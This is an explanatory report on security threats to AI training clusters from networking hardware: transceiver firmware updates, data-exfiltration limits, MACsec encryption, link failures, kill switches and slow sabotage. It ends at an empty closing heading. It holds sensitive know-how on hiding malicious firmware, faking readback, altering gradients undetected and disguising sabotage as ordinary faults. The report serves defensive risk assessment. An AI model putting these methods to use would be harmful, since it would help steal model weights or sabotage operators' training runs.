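# Security risks of networking and interconnect hardware in AI training clusters

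## How the network of a training cluster is built and managed

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of processors working together on one job. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images and are now the usual chips for AI computation. The broader term "accelerator" covers GPUs, Google's TPUs and other specialised chips. The network between the processors consists of optical fibres and copper cables, modules that turn electrical signals into light, cards that connect each server, and switches that forward the data. Most of these parts contain a small computer with its own software, which the maker can usually update after installation. An attacker who controlled that software might copy the model, corrupt it, break into neighbouring machines or stop the job. What an attacker could do through a given part depends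 largely on where it is in the network.

### One training step through the hardware

NVIDIA (2025) has published a reference design, DGX SuperPOD, for clusters of its GB200 processors. Each rack holds 72 GPUs. According to the design's *Network Fabrics* chapter, the rack contains 18 compute trays, which are thin servers with four GPUs each, and 9 trays of switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range interconnect.

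Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In the simplest arrangement every GPU holds a full copy of the weights and works on a different share of the training data. It calculates a gradient: for each weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the model's error. The GPUs then average their gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. With N GPUs, current weights w, gradients g₁ to g_N and a step size η, the new weights are

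w′ = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Real training uses more elaborate rules, but they also start from the average. Engineers call the process of summing and sharing the result an all-reduce. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes much of the bursty traffic inside a cluster to all-reduces.

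Gradients travel between GPUs in the same rack over NVLink, which NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes as fast, direct memory access between GPUs. Traffic to another rack leaves through a network adapter (NIC), the card that connects a server to the cluster network. The adapter uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to take data straight from memory without involving the server's main processor. Some adapters, called DPUs, have their own processors and operating system.

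An optical transceiver, a module that plugs into the adapter, turns the electrical signal into light and sends it down a fibre. At the other end, a second transceiver, in a switch, turns it back. The switch looks up the destination and forwards the data through another transceiver, often to another switch. The data eventually reaches the target server's adapter and then the memory of a GPU in that server. For this network between racks, NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* allows either Ethernet or InfiniBand, which was built for RDMA.

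Gradients cross the network at every training step. Weights often cross it too, because the largest models do not fit into one GPU's memory and are spread over many GPUs, which pass pieces of the model or intermediate results to one another. Training data comes in from storage, and checkpoints go back to it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of training, from which the job can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that it is also a portable copy of the model.

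A thief would want the weights most because, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024), they condense all the computing power, data and research behind a model. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A saboteur would have more use for the gradients and the training data, since changing either changes what the model learns.

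### How many parts there are

NVIDIA builds the DGX SuperPOD from "scalable units" of eight racks. The table shows how the contents of one rack add up across a unit and across a cluster of about 20,000 GPUs.

| Component | One rack | 8 racks | 278 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 576 | 20,016 |
| Compute trays (servers) | 18 | 144 | 5,004 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 72 | 2,502 |
| Transceivers between racks, upper estimate | – | about 2,300 | about 120,000 |

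The last row is a rough estimate. It assumes one network port per GPU, all-optical links with a module at each end, and two layers of switches in the eight-rack unit and three in the large cluster. Using copper cables for short runs or modules that serve two ports would lower the number, while including the storage and management networks would raise it. In *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation says a single GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. GB200 clusters vary in size, so this figure is hard to interpret without a GPU count. Under the assumptions above, it would correspond to roughly 3,000 to 4,600 GPUs.

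### Management channels, firmware and updates

Gradients, weights and training data travel over the data path. Operators use management channels to configure, monitor and update the hardware. NVIDIA's design has five networks: NVLink, the compute network between racks, the storage network, and two management networks. In-band management reaches a server through its running operating system and uses the same Ethernet equipment as the storage network. Out-of-band management has its own physical network and still works when the operating system has crashed. Cisco's design for the later GB300 racks, which comes in layouts of 144 to 1,152 GPUs, also keeps the out-of-band network separate.

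The out-of-band network connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that can control the server even when the main system is off. Administrators use it to restart a machine remotely or find out why it failed. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can also change the machine's startup settings, install firmware and control what the machine boots. The 20,000-GPU cluster has about 5,000 BMCs in its compute trays, one per tray, and more in its switches and storage.

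A transceiver has a much simpler management channel, a two-wire connection that links it to the switch or adapter holding it and carries no gradients. *CMIS*, a white paper from OIF, the industry body that maintains the Common Management Interface Specification, explains that the host switch or adapter controls this connection and uses it to identify the transceiver, set it up, read its alarms and upgrade it.

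Most of the data sent back over the management channels is telemetry, which consists of measurements that components report about their state and traffic to the operator or, in some arrangements, to a vendor. A BMC reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. A transceiver reports its temperature, its voltage and whether it has lost the light signal. Without these readings, an operator would struggle to find one failing part among a hundred thousand.

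Firmware is software stored in a hardware component that controls how the component works. To update it remotely, an operator gets a new version from the vendor and sends it over a management channel. The component then writes the new version to its memory and restarts. Large clusters need remote updates because nobody could update a hundred thousand modules by hand. However, a remote update could also make a component harmful even if it was harmless on delivery.

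Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware threats among the most significant for an AI data centre, including threats to the firmware of network adapters, GPUs, storage controllers and BMCs. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, so many ordinary security tools cannot inspect it. It also remains in place after the operating system is reinstalled or even the disk is replaced.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the two usual firmware defences in *Part II* of a study of hardware-enforced guarantees for AI chips. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection makes the device refuse firmware with a version number lower than one stored in secure memory, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw. Neither defence is complete. An attacker with physical access to the device can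 sometimes disturb its power supply at the moment of the signature check so that the check wrongly succeeds. More important for a cluster, the check verifies who issued the firmware but not what the firmware does.

### Four kinds of access

A compromised component could give an attacker up to four kinds of access: reading traffic, altering traffic, reaching other machines, and stopping service.

A compromised component can read traffic by copying the data that passes through it. A link in NVIDIA's design carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second, and RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes, so a terabyte could pass over one link in 20 seconds. Getting the copy out of the building is harder, because the component needs a route to the outside and has to use it without being noticed. RAND's stricter recommendations therefore include hardware that caps the rate at which data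 can leave the place where the weights are stored. Encryption also helps, provided that the compromised component is not one of the two endpoints that hold the keys.

An attacker who can alter network traffic can sabotage training. If the attacker adds an error d to one GPU's gradient before the gradients are summed, the average of the N gradients shifts by d/N. All N copies of the model then take the same wrong step, so comparing them would not reveal the error. If the attacker instead changes the finished average on its way back to some of the GPUs, the copies drift apart and a comparison would show it. Checksums catch accidental errors, but a device that can rewrite the data can often rewrite the checksum too. Only a cryptographic check with a key the device lacks would stop this. Defective chips can also return wrong results without raising an alarm, a problem Guo and Tomlinson discuss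 as silent data corruption. An operator who finds bad numbers would probably suspect a defective chip before an attack.

An attacker can also use a compromised component to reach other machines and read their memory, steal passwords or install software. For this kind of attack, what the component can control matters more than its position on the data path. A baseboard management controller (BMC) handles no gradients, but it can control which software its server starts. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management layer a multiplier because a compromise there can spread across a cluster.

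Stopping service is the easiest attack because the attacker doesn't need to understand the traffic, only to drop a link or disable a device at a bad moment. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. They also note that hardware in these clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, which would help a patient saboteur pass off attacks as ordinary failures.

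### Three ways in

The maker may build a hidden function that gives access into the chip or firmware before delivery, either by its own choice or because a government compels it. An employee or subcontractor acting alone could also add one. Signature checks do not help, because the maker signs the firmware. Buyers cannot easily switch suppliers either, as the Foundation for American Innovation observes that few vendors make the key hardware for AI clusters, which weakens buyers' bargaining position. Detection then depends on someone outside the company examining the product or observing the hidden function in use.

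A firmware update may add a hidden function to hardware that was clean when it arrived, so an inspection before purchase would find nothing. The attacker needs the vendor's cooperation, its signing key, or control of its firmware build system. If a device does not check signatures, an administrator's account at the operator may be enough. An update does leave traces, such as a changed version number, a date, and a file that an analyst can compare with the previous one.

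Finally, an outsider can exploit a flaw that the maker left by mistake. The attacker needs no accomplice at the vendor but must be able to reach the vulnerable part, which usually requires some existing access to the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several such flaws in BMCs, including interfaces that allowed full remote control and routes from the controller into the server.

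An attack can combine these. For example, an intruder might exploit a flaw in management software and then use it to push altered firmware to every switch. Assessing a case therefore requires knowing what access the attacker would gain, who would have to be compromised first, and what would reveal the attack, as well as whether a component could be malicious. Attacks that are harder to detect are often harder to carry out. A backdoor from the maker can be nearly invisible but requires the maker's complicity or a serious breach of its security, while an unpatched controller is open to many more people and leaves more evidence. Evidence is scarcer on the data path. Accelerator networks lack the inspection points on which ordinary security standards rely, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and the usual monitoring may be infeasible at the speeds these networks run.

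### RAND's security levels

The protection a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report was an early attempt to set this out for AI companies. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels based on the attacks a system at each level can probably withstand.

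| Level | Attacks that the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND's list covers network hardware under supply-chain attacks on "services and equipment the organization uses", and under eavesdropping and wiretaps. SL3 includes security-minded sourcing of hardware, and SL4 includes an audit of the source code behind the hardware in use. RAND reports that the experts agreed fairly well about ordinary digital break-ins but gave widely varying answers about supply chains, wiretaps and physical access. Most of the risks of interconnect hardware therefore fall in the areas where the experts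 disagreed most. RAND considered only theft, so it did not cover altered gradients or stalled training runs.

Several documents have extended the levels, though nothing has replaced them. The most detailed is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It requires that links between accelerators, including NVLink, be encrypted and that accelerators reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Operators would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check whether these protections work. However, the specific firmware requirements cover only accelerators. For verifying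 how other components start up, the draft refers to existing government frameworks, so only general rules apply to adapters, switches and transceivers.

RAND has applied its method to related subjects. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of levels. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running models after training. Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a NIST framework for a July 2026 workshop on AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, released the same month, concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards. It lists tampering with networking equipment among the threats but leaves the supply chain to a separate project.

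## What a compromised optical transceiver could and could not do

In August 2026 Reuters reported that US officials were drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. The official reason is to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, planting malware or interrupting service at US data centres, according to Schuman (2026) in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*. A module could interrupt service just by ceasing to pass light. Whether a module could steal a model or spread malware depends on what it contains, who can change its firmware, and where it could send anything it copied.

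### Inside the module

A data-centre transceiver is a metal case about as long as a finger. One end plugs into a switch or network adapter, and the other takes a fibre. One or more lasers produce the light, and a driver circuit or modulator varies it to represent bits. A photodetector turns incoming light back into an electrical signal. Most modules for fast links use a format called PAM4, which has four levels of brightness instead of two, so each pulse represents two bits. The levels blur into one another in transit, so most of these modules also contain a digital signal processor (DSP), which sharpens and retimes the signal. Some modules also correct transmission errors.

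All the gradients, weights and training data on the link pass through the DSP, but not through the module's microcontroller. The microcontroller is a small processor that adjusts the laser, measures temperature and voltage, and handles messages from the host, which is the switch or adapter that holds the module. The module also stores its firmware and details such as its serial number in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.

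OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) defines how the microcontroller and the host exchange messages over the two-wire management bus. The module can only respond to the host or raise a signal to request attention, and it cannot access the host's memory over this bus.

The management channel is too slow to carry the cluster's traffic, but it can change the firmware of the DSP that does. OIF lists code for internal devices such as DSPs among the things a firmware update may contain. The chip's circuits limit what new firmware could make it do. At hundreds of gigabits a second, fixed circuits do most of the signal processing and firmware adjusts their settings. An attacker who can only replace firmware would therefore probably struggle to make an ordinary DSP search the traffic for model weights. A manufacturer that designed extra circuits into the chip could do much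 more.

### How a module receives new firmware

CMIS has included a standard firmware update procedure, optional for modules, since revision 4.0 in 2019. *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)* (Lim and Forsythe, 2024), an OIF webinar by two engineers from component makers, describes updates as the most common use of the message system this procedure uses. A module typically has room for two firmware images, A and B, and sometimes a factory image. The host replaces the image that is not running.

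| Step | What the host does | What the module does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sends the file's size and, if the vendor uses one, a header | Prepares or erases the inactive memory bank; may reject a wrong file |
| Write blocks | Sends the file in pieces of up to 116 or 2,048 bytes, depending on the method | Stores the pieces |
| Complete | Declares the file finished | Checks the image and reports success or failure |
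| Run | Orders a switch to the new image | Restarts on the new image, in some models without interrupting traffic |
| Commit | Accepts the new image | Makes the running image the default after every restart |

Until the operator commits the new image, a restart brings back the old one. Lim and Forsythe advise operators to commit only after traffic flows normally and no alarms remain. Loading a file can take about an hour, but a module that handles commands in the background can keep working during the load. The operator can then switch to the new image at a quiet time.

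The host issues every command in this procedure, so a module cannot fetch an update for itself and its maker cannot push one to it directly. To change the firmware of modules already in a cluster, an attacker has to control the host's management software or get the operator to install a malicious file. An operator that routinely installs the maker's updates would unknowingly install a malicious one if someone had tampered with the file at the source. The standard also allows makers to add their own commands and update methods, which a buyer would have to ask about separately.

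At the "complete" step, the module checks the file for damage by calculating a checksum, a number derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the expected one. Anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. The maker's signature would show where the file came from, but the update procedure in CMIS 5.3 does not require one. OIF warns that hosts should not rely on every module to fully validate an image. Passwords do not appear to protect the update either, because revision 5.0 ruled out password protection for the standard's own features.

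Lim and Forsythe explain that the designers deliberately left file signatures, security and encryption to the module maker. When they designed the procedure in 2018, companies that made host equipment wanted to transfer the file without processing it. Lim and Forsythe say the maker is responsible for identifying or signing the file so that the module accepts only the correct one. A module can therefore comply with the standard whether it checks signatures thoroughly or checks nothing.

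Revision 5.3 added an optional identity check. The host can query a module's security features, and the module replies with the security commands it supports, the number and format of its certificates, and the format of its signatures. The reply contains no measurement of the firmware. To check the module's identity, the host creates a random message and sends the module a short fingerprint of it. The module signs the fingerprint with a private key that the maker installed during manufacture. The host then verifies the signature with the public key in the module's certificate. The certificate also contains the module's serial number and product ID.

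A counterfeit without the key would fail this test, but a genuine module with malicious firmware from its maker would pass, because the test verifies only that the module holds the right key. OIF describes the test as a basis for assuring integrity as well as authenticity, and a maker could build a module whose protected hardware will not start altered firmware. The test does not verify whether the maker has done so.

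An operator might instead read the firmware back and compare it with the original file. CMIS makes readback optional too, and Lim and Forsythe note that makers may leave it out for security reasons. Even if a module supports readback, its own firmware handles the request, so malicious firmware could return a clean copy.

### Copying a model as it passes

A weight file of one terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing by the speed of a channel gives the time it needs to carry the file:

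- Data path at 800 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² / (8 × 10¹¹) = 10 seconds
- Management bus at an assumed 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A management bus ten times as fast would still need nine days to transfer the file. The file passes through the module in 10 seconds, but stealing it would require the module to store a copy or send one elsewhere. Ordinary modules have only enough memory for their own firmware and settings.

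Besides being slow, the management bus is a poor way to get stolen data out because it connects only to the host, and the host controls what is read. The host's software would have to collect the stolen data for three months and forward it. An attacker with that much control of the host would not need the module. If the host is a switch, the attacker could copy the traffic there directly.

The module could also add its own messages to the link and address them to a machine that the attacker controls. This route would be fast enough. However, the network between racks does not need an internet connection, and in NVIDIA's design it is separate from the storage and management networks. The messages would therefore have to reach a second compromised machine with an outside connection. They would also take up capacity and leave traces, such as one end of the link counting more arriving messages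 than the other end sent.

Third, a compromised transceiver could hide a signal in small variations of its light for someone who has tapped the fibre. But that person could already read unencrypted traffic from the fibre, and would gain little from the transceiver.

How much of the file passes through one module depends heavily on how the operator divides the work. If the 72 GPUs of a rack share one copy of a one-terabyte model, each GPU holds about 14 gigabytes, and a link that carries one GPU's part of a checkpoint carries 1/72 of the file. In other training methods, each GPU gathers the pieces it lacks from the others at every step, and in some layouts nearly the whole model could cross a single link. Between switches, a link may carry fragments from many GPUs at once.

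A thief would have to work out where each of these fragments belongs. The weights also change at every training step, so fragments collected over several hours would come from different versions of the model. Copying a finished model as it moves to storage or to another site would be much easier, if the compromised module happened to be on the link carrying it.

Small secrets do not have these problems, because a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes and fits into one reply on the management bus. A module could obtain such a key only if a program sent it over the link unencrypted, which well-designed software avoids. However, a stolen password or key can be worth more to an intruder than a few gigabytes of weights.

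### Programmable processing in a pluggable module

To steal or alter selected data, a transceiver must be able to recognise it. *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the HotNets networking workshop, proposes building this ability into transceivers for legitimate uses. Telecom companies own thousands of old switches that cannot filter or measure traffic in modern ways. Replacing the transceivers would add these functions without replacing the switches.

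Their prototype uses the SFP+ format, a small module for links of about 10 gigabits a second. It contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA has about 200,000 logic elements and 13.3 megabits of on-chip memory, and a separate flash memory holds 128 megabits. As a test, the researchers built a program for network address translation, which rewrites the addresses in passing messages. The program, a small processor and the interfaces at both ends together used 16% of the chip's basic logic blocks and 26% of its larger memory blocks, which leaves plenty of room for other functions. The researchers aim to keep the module's power use within the 1 to 3 watts of a standard transceiver.

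The researchers used a commercial module based on a reference design from the chip maker Microchip, so they did not need special hardware. They mention other commercial modules that contain small processors or FPGAs, although as far as they know these perform only fixed tasks. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a standard-looking case contains only standard parts.

The 128-megabit flash chip holds 16 megabytes, about one sixty-thousandth of the weight file, and an 800-gigabit link carries that much data in 0.16 milliseconds. An 800-gigabit module also handles 80 times as much traffic as an SFP+ link, so the prototype does not show that similar processing would fit into the modules of a new training cluster. A manufacturer that designs its own chips might be able to fit it, since custom circuits usually need less power than an FPGA for the same work. Circuits hidden inside the DSP would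 be harder to find than an extra chip on the board.

Tulumello and colleagues also envision updating the module over the network. Special packets would carry a new configuration, and the module would authenticate them, write the configuration to its flash memory and restart. In a more ambitious version, the module could also send and receive its own traffic. The paper does not demonstrate either capability. If a hostile manufacturer secretly built in either one, the module could receive commands through the data path without using the host's management software.

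Sabotage would be easier than theft, because changing a gradient requires neither storage nor a way to get data out of the building. The module would still have to find the right numbers in the traffic, change them and recalculate the checksums at full speed. Cruder interference needs no extra hardware, since CMIS already allows modules to send test patterns or a replacement signal in place of the host's traffic.

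### Attacking the host

Malware could spread from a module only by entering the host through the module's replies. A switch reads a module's memory when a technician plugs the module in, and keeps reading its temperature, alarms and other values. If a reply includes its own length and the host's software copies that many bytes into a space that is too small, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. A carefully prepared reply can use this flaw, called a buffer overflow, to make the host run the attacker's code.

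OIF advises hosts that receive an unexpectedly long reply to process it only up to the length they know. The advice is meant to keep hosts compatible with later revisions of the standard, but a host that follows it would also avoid this kind of overflow. Names and descriptions from the module could also cause trouble, because they may end up in logs or on an administrator's screen, where poorly written software can mishandle unusual characters. The identity check in revision 5.3 exposes counterfeit modules, but it also requires the host to read certificates, which a hostile module could malform. Certificates have a complicated structure, and those with larger keys run to 1,200 or 1,500 bytes. Programs that read certificates have had serious flaws in the past.

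A compromised module could also delay the host. Simpler modules block all other access while they carry out a command, and the standard lets them advertise a maximum duration of up to about five seconds. If a module never finished, software waiting for it might hang until the host reset the module.

A module that compromised its host could do much more than it could alone. The software that manages transceivers often runs with high privileges on a switch. An intruder with those privileges might copy traffic from every port and reach the operator's management network, which offers a better route to the outside. But the attacker needs a flaw in the software that the host runs. Large cloud companies often use their own switch software, and a module maker may never see its code. Once the operator fixes the flaw, that route is closed to every module in the cluster.

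Schuman reports that analysts and consultants consider the security concern about Chinese transceivers valid but currently hypothetical. An operator can already test its exposure by plugging a test device into the port that returns malformed replies, and checking whether the host's software crashes, hangs or accepts data it should reject.

### The dispute over the risk

The main technical argument for restrictions concerns firmware. Makers treat it as proprietary, so buyers usually cannot inspect the source code, and an update can change a module's behaviour long after a buyer has tested it. CMIS does little to address these concerns because it standardises only how an update reaches the module, and the maker decides what the update contains.

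Cignal AI, an optical equipment market research firm, sees "no bona fide security risk". It argues that transceivers have no external management connection and that the surrounding equipment, which is not Chinese, manages them. Routers and telecom base stations are more exposed in this respect, because an outsider might log in to them over a network. However, an operator could still install a malicious firmware file on a transceiver, or a hidden function in it could respond to a pattern in the traffic. Host equipment from a trusted maker also offers limited protection if it passes firmware files to the transceiver without checking them.

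Cignal AI adds that modules cannot store or analyse data, particularly at the speeds involved. This is convincing for storing anything as large as a model. A simple module cannot analyse data either, but FlexSFP shows that a transceiver can contain general packet-processing circuits, at least at lower speeds. CMIS 5.3 also includes an optional command for RMON statistics, a long-established set of traffic counts, so the standard allows for modules that recognise Ethernet messages.

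These objections weaken the claim that a module could steal a whole model. They apply less to sabotage or interruption, which require no outside connection and almost no memory. Cignal AI's remaining argument is that large cloud companies often encrypt their links anyway. Encryption would protect against more of these attacks, but only where it is in the right place.

### Link encryption with MACsec

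MACsec is a standard for encrypting Ethernet traffic between two neighbouring devices, such as an adapter and a switch. The devices share a secret key. The sender encrypts the contents of each Ethernet message, or frame, and adds a sequence number and a cryptographic check value. The receiver decrypts the frame and discards it if the check value is wrong or the frame repeats an earlier one. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each frame, less than 1% of a frame that carries 4,096 bytes of data.

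Encryption protects against a compromised module only if the data is encrypted before it reaches the module. The encryption circuit can be in the switch chip, in the adapter, or in a separate chip between the switch chip and the port. The module then handles only ciphertext and never holds the key. If the module did the encryption, it would receive readable data from the host and hold the key. Both ends of the link need suitable hardware, so a switch that supports MACsec cannot protect a link to an adapter that does not.

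If traffic is encrypted and decrypted outside the transceivers, a compromised module cannot read weights, and it cannot meaningfully change a gradient because the receiver would discard the altered frame. It also cannot insert its own frames into the protected traffic, which would be the fastest way to exfiltrate data. It can still drop frames or cut the link. MACsec encrypts each link separately, so each switch decrypts the data before sending it on, and a compromised switch can read all the traffic passing through it. Encryption from adapter to adapter would avoid this.

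MACsec also leaves some information visible. In its usual form it does not hide the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver, and an observer can measure the size, number and timing of the frames. The bursts at the end of each training step would show how fast the job is running and when it stops. They might also reveal roughly how large the model is. In a common version of all-reduce, N GPUs form a ring and pass parts of their gradients around it. If each GPU has S bytes of gradients, it sends

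2 × S × (N − 1) / N

bytes in every step, or nearly 2S when N is large. An observer who counted the bytes could halve the total to estimate S, and from that the number of weights. Real clusters divide the traffic between NVLink and several layers of the network, so the estimate from a single link would be rough.

It is unclear how many training clusters use MACsec. Cignal AI writes that large cloud companies specify it "in many cases", but gives no figures and does not distinguish links inside a cluster from links between data centres. Clusters that run on InfiniBand need a different method because MACsec works only with Ethernet. The draft SL5 standard treats encryption between accelerators as something for AI companies to adopt in future, and apparently not as normal practice today.

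An operator can check its own cluster by looking at the port settings at both ends of each link. It should also check that the ports reject unencrypted frames, because some configurations fall back to unencrypted traffic when the two devices fail to agree on a key. A module that could disrupt the key exchange might cause this failure and then read the traffic.

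## How link failures disrupt training runs

Encryption does not stop a transceiver from cutting its own link. One dead link can hold up tens of thousands of GPUs in a training cluster, because they all exchange gradients at every training step.

### Why the slowest link sets the pace

Companies usually train large models synchronously, which means that all GPUs work on the same step at the same time. The average gradient needs a contribution from every GPU, so it is complete only when the last one arrives. If the N transfers in an exchange take times t₁ to t_N, the exchange takes

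T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_N)

The more links a cluster has, the more likely it is that one of them will delay a training step. If each of 18,500 links has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being late during a given step, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.99999¹⁸⁵⁰⁰, or about 17%. About one step in six would then be slow.

A link "flaps" when it goes down and soon comes back. The network adapter resends the missing data, and the job loses a little time. If the link stays down, the adapter eventually stops retrying and the connection fails. The communication software, usually NVIDIA's NCCL library, may then leave the job hanging. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hung job writes nothing to its logs until NCCL times out after 30 or 60 minutes. The operator then has to find the fault, replace the machine, load the last checkpoint and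 repeat the lost work.

In a large cluster, even a fraction of a second's delay in rerouting traffic around a failed link can slow data exchanges. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated a cluster of 256,000 GPUs in which the link between one adapter and its switch failed. All data sent over that link was lost until the network rerouted the traffic. The slowest exchanges took 53% longer when rerouting took 100 milliseconds, and 260% longer when it took 300 milliseconds.

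### What operators have recorded

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 58.7% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and automation handled all but three of the interruptions with little help from staff.

Alibaba's 2024 paper on HPN, its network for training language models, reported failure rates for individual links and switches. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which repeats the figures, 0.057% of the links between adapters and their first switch failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches crashed or had critical errors. At that link failure rate, 16,384 links would have about 17 failures in 54 days. Meta's 35 interruptions from switches and cables are of the same order, and they also include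 faults further up the network.

The table compares the network's share in four records. The figures for Alibaba and Microsoft Azure come from *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on tolerating network faults.

| Operator | What the operator counted | Network's share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 419 unexpected interruptions of one training run | Switches and cables 8.4%, adapters 1.7% |
| Alibaba | All training failures | Adapters 9.1%, optics 6.7% |
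| Azure | Failures in InfiniBand clusters | 8.3% |
| ByteDance | About 55,000 incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months | InfiniBand errors 2.9% |

ByteDance's share is low partly because its count includes small jobs, programming errors and deliberate restarts. Another 9.9% of its incidents were hung jobs, some of which had network causes.

The best records from larger clusters come from OpenAI and Microsoft. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes MRC, a protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths and abandons a path within tens of microseconds of losing data on it. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, one transceiver in a switch malfunctioned, and its four links repeatedly dropped and recovered for a minute. Those links served only three of the roughly 12,500 machines in the job, yet the whole job ran about 25% slower for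 that minute, then returned to full speed without a restart. In a run on 75,000 GPUs, operators restarted switches in the upper layer four times. In the case that the paper shows in detail, throughput dipped when the switch first failed, and the restart did not affect it.

Some published estimates are much more pessimistic. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is correct, since five years is 43,800 hours and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes, but the five-year life is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measurement. Alibaba's measured failure rate is about 30 times lower, which would put failures about 13 hours apart.

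### A kill switch in the firmware

In *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, an opinion piece arguing for restrictions on Chinese modules, former US Federal Communications Commission adviser Evan Swarztrauber writes that compromised firmware "could potentially degrade or disable optical links". A hidden function that disabled many modules when it received a signal would be a kill switch. The damage would depend on how many modules failed together.

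Take a cluster with 18,500 optical links. It would need 37,000 modules, about twice the number that the Foundation for American Innovation gives for a GB200 cluster. At Alibaba's rate, the expected number of accidental failures is

18,500 × 0.00057 ≈ 10.5 a month

or one every three days. Now suppose that one maker supplied a fifth of the modules and that technicians installed them without regard to make. A link fails if the module at either end fails, so the maker could take down 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the links, or 6,660. That is more than fifty years of accidental failures in a moment.

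Training would stop and the operator would notice at once. The operator could also soon rule out coincidence, because if failures were independent, the chance of even ten in the same hour would be about 1 in 10²⁵. Accidents sometimes take down many links together, but those links usually share a switch or a power supply. If the dead links were scattered across the building and shared only a brand and firmware version, the operator would suspect the maker. An operator needs an up-to-date inventory of modules and firmware versions to spot this pattern quickly.

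A maker could therefore probably use a kill switch only once, and would want to save it for a moment such as a military crisis. Timing it is also difficult. A module could count its own hours of operation, but modules installed in different months would then fail in different months. To make them fail together, the attacker needs a common signal, such as a traffic pattern the modules can recognise or a command from compromised host software.

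The length of the outage depends on how the modules fail. If they only stop transmitting, a restart might bring them back. If they erase their own firmware and have no intact factory image, technicians must replace all 7,400. At an assumed five minutes each, that is 617 hours of work, or 31 hours for a team of 20 with enough spares.

Neither Swarztrauber nor any of the operators above reports deliberate sabotage through a network component. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the operators sort interruptions by the part that failed, and a sabotaged module would probably appear in their tables as faulty optics.

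### Slow faults

An attacker who wanted to delay a rival for months would do better to imitate ordinary faults, which are common. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which network faults slowed 40–50% of large training jobs, by 15–35% on average. A run that should take 90 days takes 106 if it loses 15% of its speed. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and hardware faults could last much longer. Meta found it hard to detect parts that were slow but still working, and one such part could hold back thousands of GPUs.

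Three or four acts of sabotage a month would also be hard to notice from the number of failures, because the operator would expect 10.5 accidental failures and the actual number commonly varies by about three in either direction. Sabotage at that rate would stand out over a year, when the operator would expect about 127 failures, give or take 11, but see around 170.

The attacker also has to choose links whose failure would disrupt the job. OpenAI leaves flapping links between switches in service and gives their repair low priority, because MRC avoids them. Sabotaging those links would attract little attention but would also do little harm. Failures of links between adapters and switches do affect the job, but operators watch these links closely. OpenAI's monitoring software tests every link in the network each millisecond. ByteDance checks its network components every 30 seconds and removes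 a machine after repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes.

A manufacturer could make all its modules slightly less reliable so that no single link stands out. If a cluster used only that manufacturer's modules, the operator would have no healthy ones to compare them with and might blame the network's design. Comparing failure rates by manufacturer and firmware version would help, but poor quality and sabotage can produce the same rates. To tell them apart, someone other than the manufacturer would have to examine the failed modules.

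### Corrupting a run without stopping it

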